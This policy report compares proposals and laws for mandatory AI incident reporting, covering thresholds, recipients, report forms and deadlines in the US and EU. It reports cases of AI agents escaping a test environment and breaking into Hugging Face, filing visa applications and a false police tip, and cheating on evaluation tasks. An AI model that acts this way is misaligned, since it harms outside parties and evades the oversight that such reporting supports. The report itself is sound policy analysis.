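# Proposals for mandatory AI incident reporting: who reports, what must be reported, and who may see it

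## What incident reporting is, and the main proposals for AI

Incident reporting means collecting accounts of accidents and close calls to learn why they happened and prevent them from happening again. Aviation, medicine, nuclear power and several other industries have done this for decades, with some reports required by law and others voluntary. Since 2024, think tanks and researchers have proposed similar systems for AI. AI companies, and in some proposals governments, users and the public, would report cases where an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

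New York State, for example, requires hospitals to report medical errors to a state database, including operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. According to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), an analysis of those reports led to new protocols in 2001, and such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. The example shows how incident reporting is meant to work but doesn't prove that it does, because a drop of eight errors in one year could be luck and the paper gives no figure from before the protocols.

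Advocates of AI incident reporting usually begin by pointing out that developers test a model under controlled conditions before release, and people then use it in settings that nobody tested. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 Stanford University paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, adds that other companies often adapt a general-purpose model for their own products and can weaken its safety features when they do. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down Tessa, a chatbot meant to give tips on healthy eating, after it reportedly gave advice that could harm people seeking help.

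Events in 2026 added a second reason. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and had been acting in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). One of the two models behind the agents had not been released. The older argument concerns failures after release, so it does not cover a test that harms another company.

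Public databases of AI incidents already exist. The best known, the AI Incident Database, opened in November 2020 and relies on members of the public to send in press articles, which editors review. By September 2023 it held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents. The AIAAIC Repository works in much the same way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses a machine-learning model to scan the news. All three depend on what journalists notice, so a failure that the press misses has little chance of being recorded.

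Press articles also leave out most of what an engineer would need. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, found that the databases record the names of systems and of the organisations using them, but much less about the model's properties, training data or evaluation results, which developers often do not publish. This is friendly criticism, since Frase sat on the board of the organisation that oversees the AI Incident Database. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point to a lack of support from industry and government. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, whereas a comparable American database on dams draws on federal programmes and dam engineers. Sean McGregor, who wrote the paper that introduced the AI Incident Database, called its achievements "far from enough" in a June 2026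 note for the database.

The databases cannot show how often AI systems fail, either. *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane's 2024 paper for the British government, opens with a count of more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014. Digital Watch's *CLTR urges UK government to create formal system for managing AI misuse* attributes the figure to the OECD's database and gives examples including a deepfake of the politician Keir Starmer and an image generator that drew Second World War soldiers inaccurately. The count is almost twenty times the AI Incident Database's total from the previous autumn. Much of the gap probably comes from how each project gathers and counts incidents.

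### Harm events, near misses and hazards

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by chance or because someone stepped in. Dixon and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when the junction happens to be empty. If the car had collided with another car there, the same mistake would have been a harm event. A hazard is an unsafe condition that has not yet led to any event, such as a software fault that makes the car overlook some stop signs but has not yet sent it through one. Here, "incident" covers harm events and near misses but not hazards.

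In both events the car did the same thing for the same reason, and only the traffic differed. The main argument for collecting near misses is that investigators can learn as much from them as from a crash, without anyone being harmed. Dixon and Frase would therefore require companies to report near misses but keep hazard reporting voluntary. The OECD classes near misses as hazards, so a legislator who adopts its terms could exclude them by accident. Wei and Heim add another stage, the "situation", for a hazard that is exposed to the outside world, such as when the faulty car has left the depot and is on a road with stop signs.

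A car crash is easy to recognise. The OECD's definition of harm also includes violations of human rights, disruption of critical infrastructure and damage to communities. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous diet advice and the person ignores it, that is a near miss, but perhaps nobody will ever recognise it as one. Much therefore depends on the reporting threshold, the rule for which events must be reported.

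### Safety learning and accountability

People want a reporting system to support safety learning, which means finding out why something went wrong and preventing a repeat. They also want it to support accountability, which means holding someone responsible, for instance through a fine or an order to fix the product. Wei and Heim argue that a single system could in theory do both but that few do, because the two aims often call for opposite designs.

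Suppose an engineer knows why a company's car ran a stop sign. If the report goes to a regulator that can fine the company, both the engineer and the company have a reason to keep quiet, and if they do, other manufacturers learn nothing from the incident. A promise of secrecy and immunity makes the engineer more likely to talk, but it also makes the report far less useful for establishing who was at fault.

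The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975 to learn from aviation incidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and has received more than two million of them. NASA removes names from the reports when it processes them, and the aviation regulator cannot use them to punish anyone, with certain exceptions.

Accountability can also prevent harm. Kesari's 2023 study, which Wei and Heim cite, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. Firms may have taken more care because they expected to have to report breaches. However, a government that chooses accountability may learn less about what causes incidents.

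The conflict is greatest when the person reporting is also the person to blame. A passenger in the car, or a pedestrian who saw it go through, has much less to fear from a regulator. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for industry to share what it has learned and a public one whose reports can lead to an audit. MedWatch, the reporting system of the US Food and Drug Administration, comes close to combining the two by requiring manufacturers to report and making reporting voluntary for doctors and patients. Healthcare providers who report have some protection from civil lawsuits, as Gailmard and colleagues note.

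### The proposals

The first of the main proposals came in March 2024, in a brief by Dixon and Frase for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They compared the AI databases and draft laws of the time with reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. They advised the US government to combine three channels: mandatory reporting, required by law; voluntary reporting by organisations and individuals; and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. The brief does not specify which companies and events the legal duty should cover.

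Their most striking evidence for mandatory reporting again comes from New York. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The comparison is rough because the voluntary system covers only events that end in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. Dixon and Frase do not estimate how large the gap would be if both systems used the same definition.

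CSET's second brief, published in January 2025, covered what a report should contain. Dixon and Frase based a standard template on existing AI databases and classification schemes and on seven reporting systems in other sectors. They wrote it for a mandatory system but said that voluntary and citizen channels could use it too. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) instead proposed a voluntary reporting hub, modeled partly on the aviation system.

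The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published its paper in June 2024, shortly before a general election. In it, Shaffer Shane cites failures reported in the press and the example of aviation and medicine to argue that the responsible ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, should not have to learn about new kinds of AI failure from the news. The paper puts three steps first, none of which places a legal duty on AI companies. The government would report incidents in its own use of AI in public services, ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are, and build up the ministry's capacity to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database. CLTR went further in September 2025, asking for new requirements in a planned UK AI bill and strong legal powers to direct companies during an acute incident, according to *Preparing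 for AI emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

Two American works from 2025 use the medical term "adverse event reporting". Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of existing systems and the design of 11 such systems. They recommend a legal duty that at first covers only a narrow set of severe events, with voluntary reporting for the rest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, supports adverse event reporting in principle but takes no position on any particular bill.

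Wei and Heim wrote a November 2025 study to help American policymakers choose among designs for incident reporting systems. They began the work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and finished it at RAND, a research organisation. They drew on the literature to identify seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, then used these to classify the systems of nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

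| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, their employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open (identity public); confidential (known only to the recipient); anonymous (known to nobody else) |
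| What happens after a report | Information sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action |

The paper is nearly neutral on whether incident reporting should be required by law. It finds that mandates have had some success with severe harm events and that voluntary channels can fill in much of the rest. It does not include a full cost-benefit analysis, and it allows that some other form of governance might achieve the same goals better. The nine industries it studies all had robust reporting systems already, so the comparison can show how those systems differ but not whether industries that have them are safer than industries that don't.

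These works are not all independent of one another, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than the number of publications would suggest. Gailmard, Spence and their co-author Daniel Ho also contributed to the California report, and Wei and Heim thank Shaffer Shane and Dixon for conversations and feedback.

In July 2025, Wei and Heim found only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI. By the time GovAI published Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* on 18 September 2026, California had adopted them too, and the Hugging Face break-in had tested the rules. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with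 the rest of the industry.

Kara looks for the gaps that such cases expose and proposes amendments to US state and EU laws. GovAI takes the legal duty to report as given and wants to extend it to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, with independent investigation of the serious ones. One of its seven recommendations is to test safe harbours, which are legal promises that a report made in good faith will not be used, or not fully used, against the company that makes it. This would be an attempt to encourage candid reports in a compulsory system, and so to combine the two aims that Wei and Heim seldom found together.

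## Who reports, who receives the report, and what it contains

### Who reports

The first recommendation from CLTR's Shaffer Shane is to extend the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Public bodies would also report when those algorithms fail, for instance when a claimant wrongly loses benefits or a student gets the wrong exam grade. The reports could go straight to a central government body, which might share them with the public.

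Ministers could probably do this without a new law, since they would be instructing their own departments. But it would cover only some of the incidents Shaffer Shane wants the science ministry to know about. The paper also lists failures of highly capable general-purpose models, misuse such as disinformation campaigns, and harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists. The other two recommendations, the search for gaps and the possible pilot database, are meant to deal with these incidents. The database would start with the most urgent gap and could later include every AI incident report that British regulators receive.

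Dixon and Frase would take reports from almost everyone, through mandatory, voluntary and citizen channels. Their design is also "federated", meaning one federal authority sets minimum requirements and each agency or outside body adapts them to its own field. They base this design on the experience of American hospitals. More than half the states base their reporting rules on one list of serious medical errors, drawn up by the National Quality Forum, a nonprofit. Some states adopted the list word for word, some added or removed events, and some wrote their own definitions, so their figures are hard to combine into a national dataset.

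GovAI's September 2026 brief focuses on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies hold most of the technical evidence, and sometimes only they can identify whose model was involved. Arnold and Llerena recount that the public learned the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were OpenAI's only when OpenAI said so. GovAI asks for reliable ways to identify whose agent acted. Without them, a victim can report an attack but may not know which company should explain it.

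New York's RAISE Act also focuses on frontier developers. It defines frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them, and the state formally designates the companies that develop them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) call the law an important step but argue that it leaves too much out.

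The clearest gap concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Their developers usually cannot see how people use them, so they have nothing to report. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain, and want the law to take into account how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. Training cost is an easier criterion to apply, though, because a developer knows it before release, whereas autonomy depends partly on how each customer sets up the model.

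A European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite gives the wider approach some support. Consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency only 10%. For AI, the nearest equivalent of the retailer is the company whose app or website the person was using. Today that is often the model's developer, but Wei and Heim think more companies could build services on several developers' models. If the law covers only the developers, a complaint to one of these companies may go no further.

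The poll also raises a problem for Dixon and Frase's framework, which leaves out complaints to companies. They expect the public to report to an outside body, but few of the consumers polled did so. China requires AI providers to run channels for users to report problems. Requiring companies to pass on serious complaints would probably catch more incidents than a government web page alone, although people may not report problems with chatbots the way they do with household goods.

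The benefit of adding each extra group of reporters is less clear. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7%. That gain is modest, but pilots usually notice when a plane hits a bird, while an AI system's user may be the only person who knows that something went wrong.

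### A legal duty or a voluntary hub

FAS supports a national hub because, it argues, the US government has no adequate way to track specific AI incidents and existing databases probably catch only a small fraction of them. A voluntary hub could start collecting the rest before Congress agrees on which events the law should cover.

Voluntary contact can also cover information that a legal definition would miss. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes developers briefing an agency on a new capability or on early findings from their own attempts to break a model. The arrangement is flexible because the two sides agree on what is useful to share, but it also lets a company leave out anything that would embarrass it.

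The record in other industries mostly favours a legal duty to report. An analysis that Wei and Heim cite estimates that manufacturers acting under their legal duty file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's system. This is good evidence that a duty produces reports, but it doesn't measure how much the regulator learns from them.

Dixon and Frase give an example closer to AI. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. In 2021 it ordered companies to report such crashes, and by May 2023 it had recorded 522. Dixon and Frase think the order likely contributed to the increase. But some increase was certain, because the first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports. There were probably also more cars with these systems on the road.

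American railways tried to copy the aviation system that supporters of voluntary reporting usually cite, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim see reasons to expect the same from AI companies, which compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. The AI industry also has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

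Some supporters of a federal database want both mandatory and voluntary reporting. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, one supporter suggests requiring reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Dixon and Frase think a voluntary channel could reduce resistance to mandatory reporting.

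A case from October 2026 falls between the two models. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that an AI model under test had filed 20 visa applications through the public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had discovered these and other incidents in late September. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the department processed none of the applications, and an official said the model had not hacked the department's systems.

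The next day, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that notifying the government of such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. It did not explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be. Anthropic had made its report while the administration's approach was still officially voluntary, but it did so less than three months after the Hugging Face break-in, when Congress was already questioning it about earlier incidents. A company under less scrutiny might not have reported without a mandate.

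### Who receives the report

Dixon and Frase want the recipient to be independent of the company. It could be a government agency, a professional association or an oversight body. They leave open whether it should also have the power to punish.

Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run the mandatory reporting systems in the nine industries they studied. The main advantage is that a regulator can act on the reports. The American road safety regulator, for example, uses drivers' complaints to open investigations and start recalls. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that letting the public report to regulators has made products safer.

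A body that cannot fine anyone may receive more candid reports. A regulator may not want to hear about every failure, since a long list of incidents can suggest that it has done its job badly. The usual model for reporting to a non-regulator is NASA's aviation reporting system. But NASA also runs the railway reporting system that few companies joined, so a neutral recipient is not enough by itself to get companies to take part.

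American governments have so far tended to choose recipients with enforcement powers. New York's law set up an agency, DIGIT, which both monitors incidents and enforces the law. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, co-chairs the White House task force. The task force called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent" use of government and other systems and told Anthropic to offer help to anyone affected. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Another developer might conclude from the task force's response that reporting an incident leads to official criticism and demands. It might also conclude that waiting is worse, since the task force warned that it would not tolerate delay.

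Having too many recipients also causes problems. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies have introduced at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. Wei and Heim warn against repeating this, whereas Dixon and Frase praise the same field for its clear, standardised rules. Both can be right, because each rule may be clear to the companies it covers while a company subject to several finds them a burden together. Wei and Heim's warning matters more for AI, because the same general-purpose model can fail in both a hospital and a bank, which may have different reporting rules.

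Anthropic notified each of the federal, state and local agencies involved in its October disclosure. Besides the visa applications, the disclosure covered a false tip about a homicide that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police. A single point of contact would have made notification simpler. The US Coast Guard already runs the National Response Center for other kinds of accident, passing reports of environmental damage to the environmental regulator and reports of train accidents to the railway regulator. A similar centre for AI could send serious cases to a regulator and the rest to a body that only studies them, although companies would have to know in advance which reports would go where.

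### CSET's reporting form

Dixon and Frase set out nine components for a standard report in their second brief. The first is the type of event, either a harm event or a near miss. The second is the type of harm: physical, environmental, economic, reputational or psychological harm, or harm to human rights or the public interest. One event can involve several types of harm. For example, a shop's facial recognition system that wrongly marks Black customers as likely shoplifters can violate their rights, distress them and cost them money.

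The third component, the mechanism of harm, covers causes. Dixon and Frase separate technical causes, such as a malfunction or corrupted training data, from other causes, such as missing safeguards or deliberate abuse. This helps investigators distinguish accidents from intentional harm.

Severity has seven parts:

- whether anyone can put the harm right
- how badly it affected people
- whether it fell more heavily on one group
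- how many people it reached
- how long it lasted
- how often it happened
- whether people could challenge the system's output or opt out

Dixon and Frase do not propose a way to turn these into a score, so two agencies could rank the same reports differently.

For the technical component, companies would have to attach three documents. A model card describes the model, its intended use, and the data used to train and evaluate it. A system card covers the wider product, including its code and any other models in it. A datasheet explains why and how the training data was collected and what it is suitable for. Dixon and Frase compare the three to nutrition labels. These documents would supply much of the information that the public databases lack, but companies are likely to resist this requirement most.

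The remaining components are easier to fill in. One covers the system's purpose, the sector, the dates, the place, the reporter and any safeguards already in place. Another identifies the companies involved and the people affected, and records whether those people were using the system. The last two, the company's response and an assessment of the ethical impact, can only be completed after the event.

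Organisations that report voluntarily would get the same form with optional fields. Members of the public could use a short version to describe what happened, which AI system was involved and the circumstances. The short version is sensible because someone who received bad advice from a chatbot cannot supply a datasheet.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a shorter list. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risks, companies that sign the code must report the timeline, the harm, those affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause. CSET's form covers harm in more detail but has no separate field for the chain of events, which is a serious omission for incidents where an AI agent takes dozens of steps before something goes wrong.

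### The form applied to the visa applications

The table is the author's illustration of CSET's form filled in for the visa case, based on public accounts. Neither Anthropic nor the State Department filed it.

| Component | Illustrative entry | Who could complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Probably a near miss, since the department processed none of the applications | Developer and department together |
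| Type of harm | Public interest: false applications in a government system | Department |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical: practice websites reportedly failed to load. Other: the model could reach live websites during a test | Developer only |
| Severity | One application in May and 19 in August; no system compromised | Department for the effects; developer only for the share of test runs that went wrong |
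| Technical information | Model under test; system card, model card and datasheet attached | Developer only |
| Context and circumstances | US government website, May and August 2026; reported by Anthropic | Either for place and dates; developer only for the purpose of the test and the safeguards in force |
| Entities and individuals | Anthropic as developer and operator; State Department affected, though not a user | Either |
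| Incident response | Anthropic notified the department, briefed the White House and restricted web access in tests | Developer |
| Ethical impact | To follow after an assessment | Developer or an outside assessor |

The entry on the cause is the weakest. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the model filed them after its practice environments failed to load. Curi and colleagues mention neither detail. Accounts of the response also differ slightly. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations, while *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that it restricted some types of access. Anthropic would have had to settle both points if the law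 had required it to file the form.

The State Department could have described the applications it received, but it could not have explained why a model sent them, how often the same test had gone wrong or which safeguards had failed. An engineer would need that information to prevent a repeat, which is the best argument for placing the main reporting duty on developers. A good system would also collect information from the affected organisation. In this case, the department knows why it processed none of the applications, which matters for deciding whether this was a near miss and what prevented the harm.

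The form has no specific field for the instructions the model received or for a log of what it did. The three technical documents describe the model in general, and they would look much the same whether or not it had filed 20 visa applications. Representative Casar's office ran into this problem with the earlier incidents at Anthropic. In a follow-up letter, it complained that the company had not fully answered questions about the task prompts, what the models' written reasoning showed, and which models and periods the company's review of 141,006 test runs covered.

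Dixon and Frase suggested part of a solution in their first brief, an automatic recorder for AI systems that, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would capture the system's surroundings and technical state during an incident. They acknowledged that companies might object for reasons of secrecy and security. A regulator could add these records to the reporting form, which Dixon and Frase intended to be adaptable. Matias and Zhang warn that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead the people who test or investigate them, so investigators would still need to treat a model's account of its own reasoning with caution. A log of the pages the model opened and the forms it submitted would be harder to dispute.

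## Which events must be reported, and how quickly

Most industries have to report only serious incidents. American hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents and collisions. Wei and Heim found that legal duties generally cover serious harm like this, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. Most proposals for AI set a lower threshold, though they differ on how low it should be.

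### Four possible thresholds

A rule that requires reports only of severe harm is the easiest to apply. People rarely overlook a death or dispute that it happened, and there should be few enough deaths for officials to look into each one. But such a rule misses every failure that someone stopped in time, as well as small harms to many people, such as when a chatbot gives thousands of users slightly wrong medical advice. Arnold and Llerena add that a government would hear about mass deaths or enormous damage even without a report.

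California, New York and Illinois have largely chosen this threshold. Their laws share a definition of "critical safety incident" that has four categories. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the second is loss of control of a model, but both count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

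Dixon and Frase would require reports of near misses and harm events but not hazards, so companies would not have to report every bug they fix. But a developer could then know about a dangerous fault in a model used by hundreds of other companies and have no duty to tell anyone until it hurt or nearly hurt somebody.

GovAI would also include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena explain that this matters because developers are likely to be the first users of their most capable models, and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. GovAI's threshold would still exclude a worrying test result that never led to an event. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a near miss inside a laboratory. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.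 If every such attempt counted, developers would have to file reports constantly.

Alejandro Ortega's 2025 paper *AI Threats to National Security Can Be Countered Through an Incident Regime* proposes that, before releasing a model, a developer file a "national security case", a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. Suppose the developer had claimed that its model could not help an amateur write working malware. If an amateur then got working malware from the model, the developer would have to report it, even if nobody ever ran the malware.

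Ortega's threshold can therefore catch some hazards that Dixon and Frase would leave out. But it excludes harm unrelated to national security, such as a chatbot's dangerous diet advice, and it does little about models that have not yet reached the filing stage. It also gives developers a reason to make vague claims, because it is hard to show that an event has weakened one. A government agency would have to check the claims before release for the threshold to work.

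Arnold and Llerena would base the threshold on how much a report could teach the government or the public about risk. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that point to advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. These criteria fit the goal of learning about safety, but "unexpected" is vague for a law. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to have the power to refine the list as they learn which events matter.

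### Near misses and the number of reports

The best figures in support of reporting near misses come from healthcare. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. A rule limited to major harm would have excluded more than 99% of those reports. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm.

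These figures show how much information a high threshold excludes, but not how much of that information is useful. Wei and Heim cite research, though, suggesting that reducing near misses can also reduce harm events. Nobody has a comparable count for AI, and the ratio could be different for a chatbot than for a hospital ward.

The same figures also support the main objection. At 300 to one, a company with ten harm events a year could have 3,000 near misses, and someone would have to read all the reports. Wei and Heim warn that if the threshold is too low, reports of little value can swamp the system, especially when many are really product complaints. AI developers could produce far more reports than a hospital does. Anthropic's review of the earlier incidents that interested Congress covered 141,006 test runs. If 1% of those had counted as near misses, that review alone would have produced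 about 1,400 reports.

Reports of near misses can have later deadlines and simpler formats than reports of severe harm. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports and would let companies combine events and remove identifying details. A regulator could then receive severe cases one at a time and near misses in a quarterly summary, for example. This seems better than leaving near misses out. But companies would do the sorting, and could hide a serious near miss in a total, so the regulator would need the power to ask for the full record of any event in the summary.

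### Evidence from data-breach laws

No study has yet measured whether requiring AI incident reports reduces harm, so the closest evidence comes from other fields. For example, Kesari found that data-breach reporting laws cut identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average.

Kesari also found a loophole in some states' laws, which exempted breaches of encrypted data because a thief normally cannot read such data without the key. Companies failed to report breaches in which the thief had taken the key too. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

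These results support mandatory reporting and suggest that one badly drafted exemption can matter a great deal. But they are limited as evidence about AI. Complaints measure harm only indirectly, because victims of identity theft often don't know how the thief got their details. And the laws covered breaches that had already happened, so the study does not test a duty to report near misses.

Carmakers found a similar weakness in rules on safety defects. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents they had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified. A company's lawyers could easily make the same kind of argument about several terms in the state AI laws, including "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased catastrophic risk".

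### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment before they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Nobody was injured and the financial loss was limited, so the break-in would not meet a threshold of severe harm.

Only the deception category of the state laws could apply, and Arnold and Llerena found it uncertain whether each part of it was met. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, so the behaviour arguably fell outside a test meant to provoke deception. The increased risk of catastrophe was the hardest part to satisfy, because the break-in was far from an event that kills 50 people.

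Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena's best objection to the law is that a company must answer difficult questions about deception and risk to know whether it must report, even though the purpose of a report is to help answer those questions.

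OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California's attorney general opened an investigation after the attack and sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A company can therefore be sued over an event it didn't have to report.

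The break-in would count as a harm event under Dixon and Frase's threshold because it imposed costs on Hugging Face. It would also count under GovAI's threshold, which would probably have covered the escape even if OpenAI had stopped the agents before they reached another company. It is less clear whether the break-in would count under Ortega's threshold. One of the two models was unreleased, so OpenAI might not yet have filed any claims about it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally block dangerous hacking, so it could have argued that its claims about the public version still held.

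Federal guidance now defines incidents more broadly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency issued in October 2026 on preparing for and handling incidents, including incidents during training. The guidance defines a "control incident" without requiring an outside victim, so an agent that escaped its developer's control could qualify even if it never reached another company's systems. The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duty to report.

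A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI revealed its part in the break-in. Like the state laws, the bill has four categories of critical safety incident, but three of them require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control. The bill would apply to any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It would also override the incident-reporting rules in the three state laws.

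The break-in looks like a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but the bill could be clearer about whether escaping a test environment is enough. The required report would give only the date, the reason the event qualified and whether it involved internal use, with further details left to later regulations. In mid-September there was still no federal law aimed specifically at developers of highly capable AI, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026).

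### The dispute in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act defines them by their results, such as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but lawyers and other commentators disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI may not have had to report it. The question is difficult partly because the EU AI Act exempts research, and the break-in happened during a test.

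OpenAI's handling of two other incidents suggests that the reporting threshold is unclear in practice. The company sent the Commission a report on an incident in May, in which thousands of its agents allegedly took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). It filed no formal report on the other, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

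In October, the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. People who described the plans said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission pursues that argument, it may have to decide how far the research exemption extends when a test harms an outsider.

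### How quickly companies must report

A short deadline lets a government warn other possible victims. A long one gives the company time to find out what happened. The main rules and bills strike very different balances:

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
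| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice for those models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| EU, AI systems in high-risk uses | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents |
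| US securities rules for public companies | 4 business days after the company decides that a cybersecurity incident matters to investors |

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have changed their minds about the reporting deadline, since an earlier discussion draft allowed 15 days. The White House task force went further in October and told companies to disclose incidents "immediately". It has since put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer.

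The EU gives companies less time to report a disruption of critical infrastructure than a death, probably because a failing power grid can keep hurting people while officials wait for the report. The rules for high-risk systems also let a company send an incomplete report first, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

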